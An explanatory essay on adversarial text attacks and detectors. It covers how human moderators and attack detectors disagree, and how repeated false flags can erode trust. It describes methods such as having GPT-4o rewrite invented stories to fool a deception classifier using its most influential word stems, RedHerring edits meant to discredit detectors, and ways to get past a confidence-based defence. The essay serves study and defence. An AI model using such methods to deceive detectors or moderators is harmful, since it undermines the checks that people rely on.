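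Tests published in 2025 and 2026 have mostly asked models about other qualities of attacked texts. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) had GPT-4 judge how natural computer code looked after attacks renamed parts of it, and compared its judgments with those of professionals with at least three years of programming experience. The two sets of judgments were consistent for every combination of attacks, but the paper tested consistency by statistical significance, which shows only that they agreed more than chance would predict. The result also may not apply to texts such as film reviews, because people expect different things from them than from code.

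*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested how well a newer model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, judged whether adversarial rewrites kept their original meaning. On 150 examples, the model agreed with each of two human annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.68 and 0.64, compared with 0.63), so by this standard it could replace either of them.

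But people can agree that a rewrite keeps its meaning and still disagree about whether it looks altered. The judge in that test also had a reference text, which moderators don't have. To test whether a current model can stand in for human readers, a study would need to compare the model's ratings with human suspicion text by text, on both attacked and unaltered texts. No such study appears to exist yet.

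### Lies rewritten to fool one judge

If people and machines rely on different evidence, an attacker should be able to fool one without fooling the other. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* tested this with true and invented autobiographical stories. The task was to judge whether a story was true, not whether a program had altered it.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each invented story in two ways. For the version meant to fool people, they told it that readers would take detail as a sign of truth. For the version meant to fool a classifier, they gave it the ten word stems that most influenced the classifier, such as "ago", "year" and "recent", and the classifier's estimate of how likely the story was to be true. This simple classifier counted words and short phrases and otherwise ignored word order.

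The 302 people in this experiment rated how detailed each story was, because earlier participants who judged truthfulness directly had done no better than chance even on the original stories. This table gives the chance that each judge would rank a random true story above a random invented one, where guessing would give 50%:

| Invented stories | Readers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 67% |
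| Rewritten to fool readers | 50% | 65% |
| Rewritten to fool the classifier | 61% | 48% |

*From Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks. The figures for the original stories come from its first study, with different readers.*

Each rewrite reduced its target, either the readers or the detector, to guessing and left the other about as good as before. The readers' figures are uncertain by about 7 points either way, but a direct test of the difference between the two rewrites was also significant. Neither the readers nor the detector was good at the task before the rewrites, so the drop to guessing was small.

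Rewrites meant to fool people also lowered the accuracy of a stronger classifier. In the first study, GPT-4-turbo rewrote the invented stories to seem truthful to people, without being told how. The word-counting classifier's accuracy stayed at 64%, but a fine-tuned language model's fell from 78% to 71%. A classifier that uses more of the text may share more cues with human readers, or it may just be more sensitive to any rewriting.

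The follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, supports the second explanation. It used a different fine-tuned classifier and attacked only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly and confidently. When Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, paraphrased the invented stories with no mention of deception, 35% of them passed as true. When it tried to make them seem true, 54% passed on the first attempt and 91% within ten attempts. It made only 4% of true stories look invented, while people did so with 52%. The classifier's mistakes therefore came partly from the way this model writes, regardless of its aim.

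Two simple programs could tell original from rewritten stories about 80% of the time, using 30 measurements of each story's style and content. Readers in the same study found Llama's rewrites as realistic as the originals. Those readers weren't asked to look for rewriting, so the two results can't be compared directly, but they show that a text can seem realistic to people and still be measurably different from the original.

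### Whether the same side is always wrong

When a person and a detector give different answers to the same yes-or-no question about a text, one of them must be wrong. A high rate of disagreement could therefore mean that one side makes nearly all the mistakes, in which case the other should decide. It could also mean that each side catches things the other misses, in which case using both would be better than using either alone.

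The second reading fits the story experiment well. Readers could still tell true stories from invented ones when the classifier no longer could, and vice versa. The evidence is weaker for adversarial text attacks. Detectors get most of their advantage from the classifier's response to the text, but it is less clear that readers notice much that detectors miss. Readers might do better on an obvious edit that doesn't affect the label, since a detector that relies on a change in the classifier's prediction will tend to miss it. Rusert's RedHerring texts are a special case because a person and a detector can disagree about them and both be right, if their verdicts address different questions.

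Even when each side has its own information, combining them may not help much. Suppose a reader has the hit and false-alarm rates from Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, a detector has the rates that Mozes and colleagues measured for FGWS, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that a text carries an attack is then:

| Reader says | Detector says | If half of the texts carry an attack | If one in a hundred does |
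|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Attacked | 96% | 19% |
| Not attacked | Attacked | 81% | 4% |
| Attacked | Not attacked | 42% | 0.7% |
| Not attacked | Not attacked | 12% | 0.1% |

*Calculated from the published rates, assuming unrelated mistakes.*

When adversarial and unaltered texts are equally common, following the detector gives the best accuracy even when the reader disagrees. The reader's verdict can still show which flags are doubtful. If both gave a graded score instead of a yes or no, combining the scores could raise the best possible accuracy from about 85% to 87%, under the bell-curve assumptions behind $d'$. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because FGWS and human readers both respond to rare words and so are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

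Where attacks are rare, the reader's verdict is more useful for sorting flagged posts. A flagged post has about an 8% chance of being an attack. If the reader agrees with the flag, the chance rises to 19%, and if the reader disagrees, it falls to 4%.

Deciding between the two readings requires knowing whether each text carries an attack and how the person and the detector each classified it. The rate of disagreement alone is not enough, because it can be the same whether or not the person catches attacks that the detector misses. Suppose the person and the detector disagree on 40 of 100 attacked texts. The detector may have caught all 40, in which case the person added nothing, or each may have caught 20 that the other missed, in which case both are useful.

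A comparison needs unaltered texts as much as attacked ones, because someone who suspects every text will also catch attacks that the detector misses. A person can recognize missed attacks if, among texts the detector passed, they call the attacked ones "attacked" more often than the unaltered ones. The same comparison among flagged texts shows whether the person can tell correct flags from false alarms. If the rates don't differ in either group, the person's verdict adds nothing to the detector's. The comparison is fair only if people judge the texts without seeing the detector's verdict and everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as an attack.

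Published studies usually lack at least one of these pieces. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) used two raters and a set of automatic checks to identify survey participants who had written their answers with a language model. The checks flagged 11 participants whose answers the raters thought were genuine, while the raters suspected 6 whom the checks had passed. The paper treats these mismatches as the raters' errors, but the counts would be the same if the checks had been wrong each time.

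*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested attacks on language models' responses with an automatic perplexity filter and with 16 expert annotators who knew which attacks were possible. The researchers knew which responses came from an attack, so they could calculate success rates for both the filter and the annotators. But those rates don't show whether the filter and the annotators missed the same responses. To find out, researchers would need to count the attacks caught by both, by only the filter, by only the annotators and by neither, and make the same four counts for false alarms.

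## What low agreement shows about trust in detectors

Because annotators agreed with the detector on only 41% of the RedHerring texts, Rusert concludes that the attack creates a lack of trust. But people can disagree with a detector they trust or obey one they distrust. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as removing a post because the detector flagged it. Trustworthiness is how well the machine does its job.

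How much people rely on a detector depends on their workload and self-confidence as well as their trust in it. A moderator with hundreds of posts left to check may confirm flags without believing them. Agreement with a detector is therefore weak evidence of trust, and it is no evidence that the detector is trustworthy unless someone knows which texts contain an attack.

Low trust in a detector is a problem only if the detector works better than people believe. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in when its navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust should also vary with the task.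 WDR, for example, warrants more trust on news items than on short film reviews.

### How disagreement could turn into distrust

Rusert's worry is about what happens over weeks or months. In one example, a spammer can't get past a website's detector and decides to discredit it. The spammer posts harmless texts with RedHerring edits, and the argument then runs as follows:

1. The detector flags a text.
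2. The moderator sees that the classifier labelled it correctly.
3. The moderator concludes that the flag was wrong.
4. After many such cases, the moderator trusts the detector less.
5. The moderator starts to ignore the detector, or the company drops it.

The company might instead pay to retrain the detector, but the spammer can repeat the attack until the cost no longer seems worthwhile.

Rusert's computer experiments support the first part of this argument well. Averaged over the 36 combinations in the main results, the detectors flagged 68% of RedHerring texts, compared with 22% of unaltered ones. The classifiers still labelled at least 92.7% of the edited texts correctly, with one exception. The paper's separate table of "false positive rates", which run from 12% to 80%, understates the attack's effect because most of its entries equal the fall in the detector's accuracy rather than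 the share of texts it flagged.

Nobody has measured whether moderators notice that the classifier was right, but they probably would with film reviews, since most people can tell a positive review from a negative one. Concluding that the detector's flag was wrong is harder to defend, because a correct label doesn't show that the text is unaltered. An attack can fail to change the label, and RedHerring is designed to keep it correct.

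Security analysts have terms for this kind of case. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intrusions. The paper distinguishes false alarms, where nothing relevant happened, from "benign triggers", where the alarm was correct but the organisation had a good reason to ignore it. An example is an alarm about an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. Other researchers use "irrelevant positive" for an alarm about a real attack that failed.

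A flag on a RedHerring text is closest to an irrelevant positive, since somebody did tamper with the text but the label is still right. A moderator who can answer only "attack" or "no attack" may have to record the flag as the detector's mistake. Adding a third answer, "altered but correctly labelled", would prevent this with almost no extra work. It would also weaken the attack, because the attacker's edits would no longer count against the detector.

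Rusert's study doesn't test whether repeated errors erode trust in a detector. It collected verdicts on single texts, and Rusert doesn't report asking the annotators how much they trusted the detector or comparing their early verdicts with their late ones. The evidence on this question comes from research on other kinds of automation.

### False alarms and the "cry wolf" effect

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms do more harm than missed warnings. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which it did in 40 of the 80 trials. A quarter of the students had no help, and the others had an alarm of varying quality:

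| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | 32 false alarms, no misses | 32 misses, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to gauge failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

*From Dixon and colleagues.*

Students whose alarm often went off for no reason did worse than students with no alarm. They still agreed with 93% of its true alarms, but they took about 1.7 seconds to respond to one, while students with a perfect alarm took 0.4 seconds. Dixon and colleagues think the students were checking the gauge first. This "cry wolf" effect appeared even though 56% of that alarm's warnings (40 of 72) were right. A moderator on a real website would probably see a far lower share of correct flags.

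The false alarms also changed what students did when the alarm was silent. This alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Instead, they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) also found that false alarms affect both how people respond to an alert and how many precautions they take without one. Moderators in Rusert's pipeline can't take extra precautions when nothing is flagged, because they never see the posts that the detector passes. They can only respond to flags more slowly or dismiss more of them.

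This is good evidence that false alarms change behaviour, although each group had only eight students and they weren't asked about trust. Students also saw after every trial whether they had been right, and they knew in advance what kind of mistake their alarm made. Moderators, by contrast, seldom find out whether a flag was correct, so their trust depends on their own verdicts, which may be wrong.

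### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

People may also give up on a machine that outperforms them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which 2,367 participants forecast outcomes such as how well admitted business students would do. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's performance, a person's performance, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus.

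In all four of these studies, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who had seen both the model's and the human's results had seen the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. When the analysis included only people who had seen the model win, the effect remained significant in three of the four studies. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in a person consistently fell much less after people saw that person make larger errors.

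*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, a 2026 conference paper by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, narrows this finding. In four experiments, people avoided an algorithm mainly after mistakes that even someone with little expertise would confidently recognise. Equally large errors that were harder to spot had less effect. Participants similarly avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake, so some apparent prejudice against machines may be a reaction to obvious errors by anyone.

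RedHerring seems well suited to producing mistakes that look blatant. When the detector flags a review because of an added "any" in "without any stickiness", most readers would see an ordinary sentence and think the flag was silly. But a correct flag on a well-hidden synonym swap would look just as silly. In one experiment by Müller-Trede and colleagues, giving people more expertise weakened the effect, so showing moderators some attacks they had missed might help.

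These experiments make it plausible that repeated false flags would lower trust, but moderators work under different conditions. Dietvorst's participants saw the true outcome after each forecast and made one choice that applied to all later forecasts, whereas a moderator can accept or reject each flag separately.

### What security teams do about false alarms

There seems to be no study of content moderators who work with an attack detector over time. Security analysts are the closest comparison, and some of them ignore alarms. In 2013, a $1.6 million system that the US retailer Target had recently installed detected the software thieves were using to steal customers' card data. One security team passed the alarm to another, which took no action. Staff had also switched off the system's ability to delete such software automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been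 sceptical of the new system, but one case can't show that earlier false alarms were the reason.

In a survey of 20 security practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. But the same paper cites an earlier study in which practitioners did not consider false alarms a significant problem. Benign triggers, which are alarms correctly set off by harmless activity, may explain part of the contradiction, since analysts can find such an alarm useless without thinking the tool malfunctioned.

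Teams can also keep using tools whose alarms are almost always unimportant. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or about two to 13 a day, were true attacks, and 49% were benign triggers.

Their own study of nine years of changes to a public collection of intrusion detection rules shows a less drastic response than dropping a detector. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alarm in a particular circumstance. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a type of attack. Of the exclusions based on a program's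 location or file name, 64% would let an attacker evade the rule by choosing the right name for a file.

Rusert's proposed defence against RedHerring is a similar kind of exclusion. It cancels a flag when the classifier's confidence in its label is high, because ordinary attacks tend to leave that confidence low. On news items, with a cutoff of about 90% confidence, the defence cut the share of RedHerring texts that FGWS flagged from 65% to 17%, but it also cut the share of PWWS attacks that FGWS caught from 97% to 89%. An attacker who knew about the check could keep changing words until the classifier's confidence in the wrong label was high. Some attacks already do this, as the "just memorable" review shows.

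To write a good exclusion, a team has to know what caused the false alarm. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 analysts reviewed six cases built from real alarms at their own security operations centre. They correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence reliably predicted who could explain an alarm. The study covers only one centre, but it suggests that a team could correctly dismiss a false alarm and then write an exclusion for the wrong cause.

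### When a moderator is right to doubt a flag

A moderator can have good reason to doubt almost every flag, even from a fairly accurate detector. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts carry an attack and the detector catches 90% of them:

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90 | 1,485 | 5.7% |
| 60% | 90 | 5,940 | 1.5% |

*Calculated for 10,000 posts, 1% of them attacked.*

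The lower rate is close to the detectors' 14% average on unaltered news items in Rusert's experiment, and the higher rate is somewhat below their average on RedHerring texts. At a 15% false alarm rate, a moderator who never made a mistake would disagree with 94% of the flags. About half of such moderators would find nothing wrong with the first 12 flagged posts they checked, and they would be right to expect the next flag to be false too.

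The detector is useful even though most of its flags are false alarms. A flagged post is about 48 times as likely to carry an attack as one that the detector passed. Moderators have to read 17 or 18 flagged posts on average to find an attack, compared with about 100 if they choose posts at random. Well-calibrated trust means doubting each flag while still using the detector to decide what to read. If the detector flagged 60% of harmless posts, moderators would have to read 67 flagged posts for each attack, and a company might reasonably decide that the detector isn't worth its cost.

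RedHerring alone is unlikely to push the overall false-alarm rate to 60%, because attackers can edit only their own posts. If 500 of the 9,900 other posts were RedHerring texts and the detector flagged 60% of them, the share of flags that were correct would fall only from 5.7% to 5.0%. The attack would do much more damage to a more precise detector, unless that detector was also better at resisting it. With a false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary posts, the same 500 posts would reduce the share of correct flags from 48% to 19%.

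These figures give the share of flags that are correct, but moderators see only how many look correct to them. Suppose a moderator has the hit and false-alarm rates that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured, and makes mistakes unrelated to the detector's. If the detector has a 15% false-alarm rate, the moderator would agree with about 24% of its flags, four times the share that are correct. Most of that agreement would be on ordinary posts that both had wrongly suspected.

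In an experiment where half of the texts carry an attack, 86% of the same detector's flags would be correct, but the same moderator would agree with only 55% of them. People who are poor at spotting attacks will therefore tend to underrate a detector in the laboratory and overrate it on a real website. Rusert's experiment, in which a program had edited two thirds of the texts, may be a poor guide to how much moderators would trust the detector at work.

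### Whether a person improves on the detector

If moderators overrule a good detector too often, the two together may do worse than the detector alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

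The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI did, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. The AI is often the better performer in attack detection. Combinations also tended to do worse on tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of answers, with a loss of 0.27.

In one of the experiments, participants had to detect fake hotel reviews, which is close to judging attacked reviews. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time when they saw the predictions of an AI that was right 73% of the time. They would also have reached 69% by copying the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and using their own judgement on the rest. With bird photographs and an equally accurate AI, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that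 people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

Overruling a correct answer and accepting a wrong one both lower accuracy, so the losses don't show that people trusted the AI too little. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, so adding a confidence score to each flag may not help moderators much. The experiments all appeared before July 2023, and with stronger AI systems, people would probably make the result worse on more tasks.

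A human check can still be worthwhile where attacks are rare. In the example with 15% false alarms, the site would delete 1,485 innocent posts if it removed every flagged post. If it removed only the flagged posts that the Dyrmishi-style moderator also called attacked, it would delete 318 innocent posts, but it would let through 36 of the 90 attacks that the detector had caught. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful an attack is compared with a wrongly removed post.

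### When agreement comes from copying

Moderators who simply confirm every flag agree with the detector 100% of the time, so high agreement can reflect over-reliance. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe apparent over-reliance as a recognised cause of bad outcomes in many uses of computer support. Even the students with the unreliable alarm agreed with 35% of its false alarms, although they knew these were common and could check the gauge. Some of those errors may have been misreadings they would have made even without an alarm.

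Recording a moderator's answer before they see the detector's verdict shows whether they copy it. The moderator reads the post and answers, then sees the classifier's label and the detector's verdict and gives a final answer. Suppose two moderators each end up agreeing with 80 of the detector's 100 flags. If one had agreed with 76 before seeing them and the other with 35, the second moderator's agreement comes mostly from the detector.

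A moderator may be right to switch to the detector's answer, since the detector may have caught something the moderator missed. To check, the team needs texts whose correct labels it knows. It can then count how often moderators switch when the detector is right and when it is wrong. Moderators who switch equally often in both cases are copying the detector without judging. Those who almost never switch, even when the detector is right, rely on it too little.

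Moderators in Rusert's pipeline receive only flagged posts, so they would know the detector's verdict even if it were hidden. To prevent this, the team would have to mix in posts that the detector passed. Using equal numbers would double the reading, so it makes sense to do this for only a small sample of the work. Passed posts alone would reveal few missed attacks, since moderators would have to read about 840 passed posts to find one in the example with 15% false alarms. Planting some known attacks is more efficient, but too many would make moderators expect attacks and suspect more ordinary posts.

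The same records could test Rusert's argument over time. If RedHerring makes moderators rely less on the detector, those who have seen many of its texts should become less willing to switch to the detector's answer on real attacks, while their blind verdicts stay about as accurate. If the blind verdicts get worse too, the cause may be fatigue or more subtle attacks. To measure trust, the team could regularly ask moderators what share of the detector's flags they think are correct and compare their answers with the true share.
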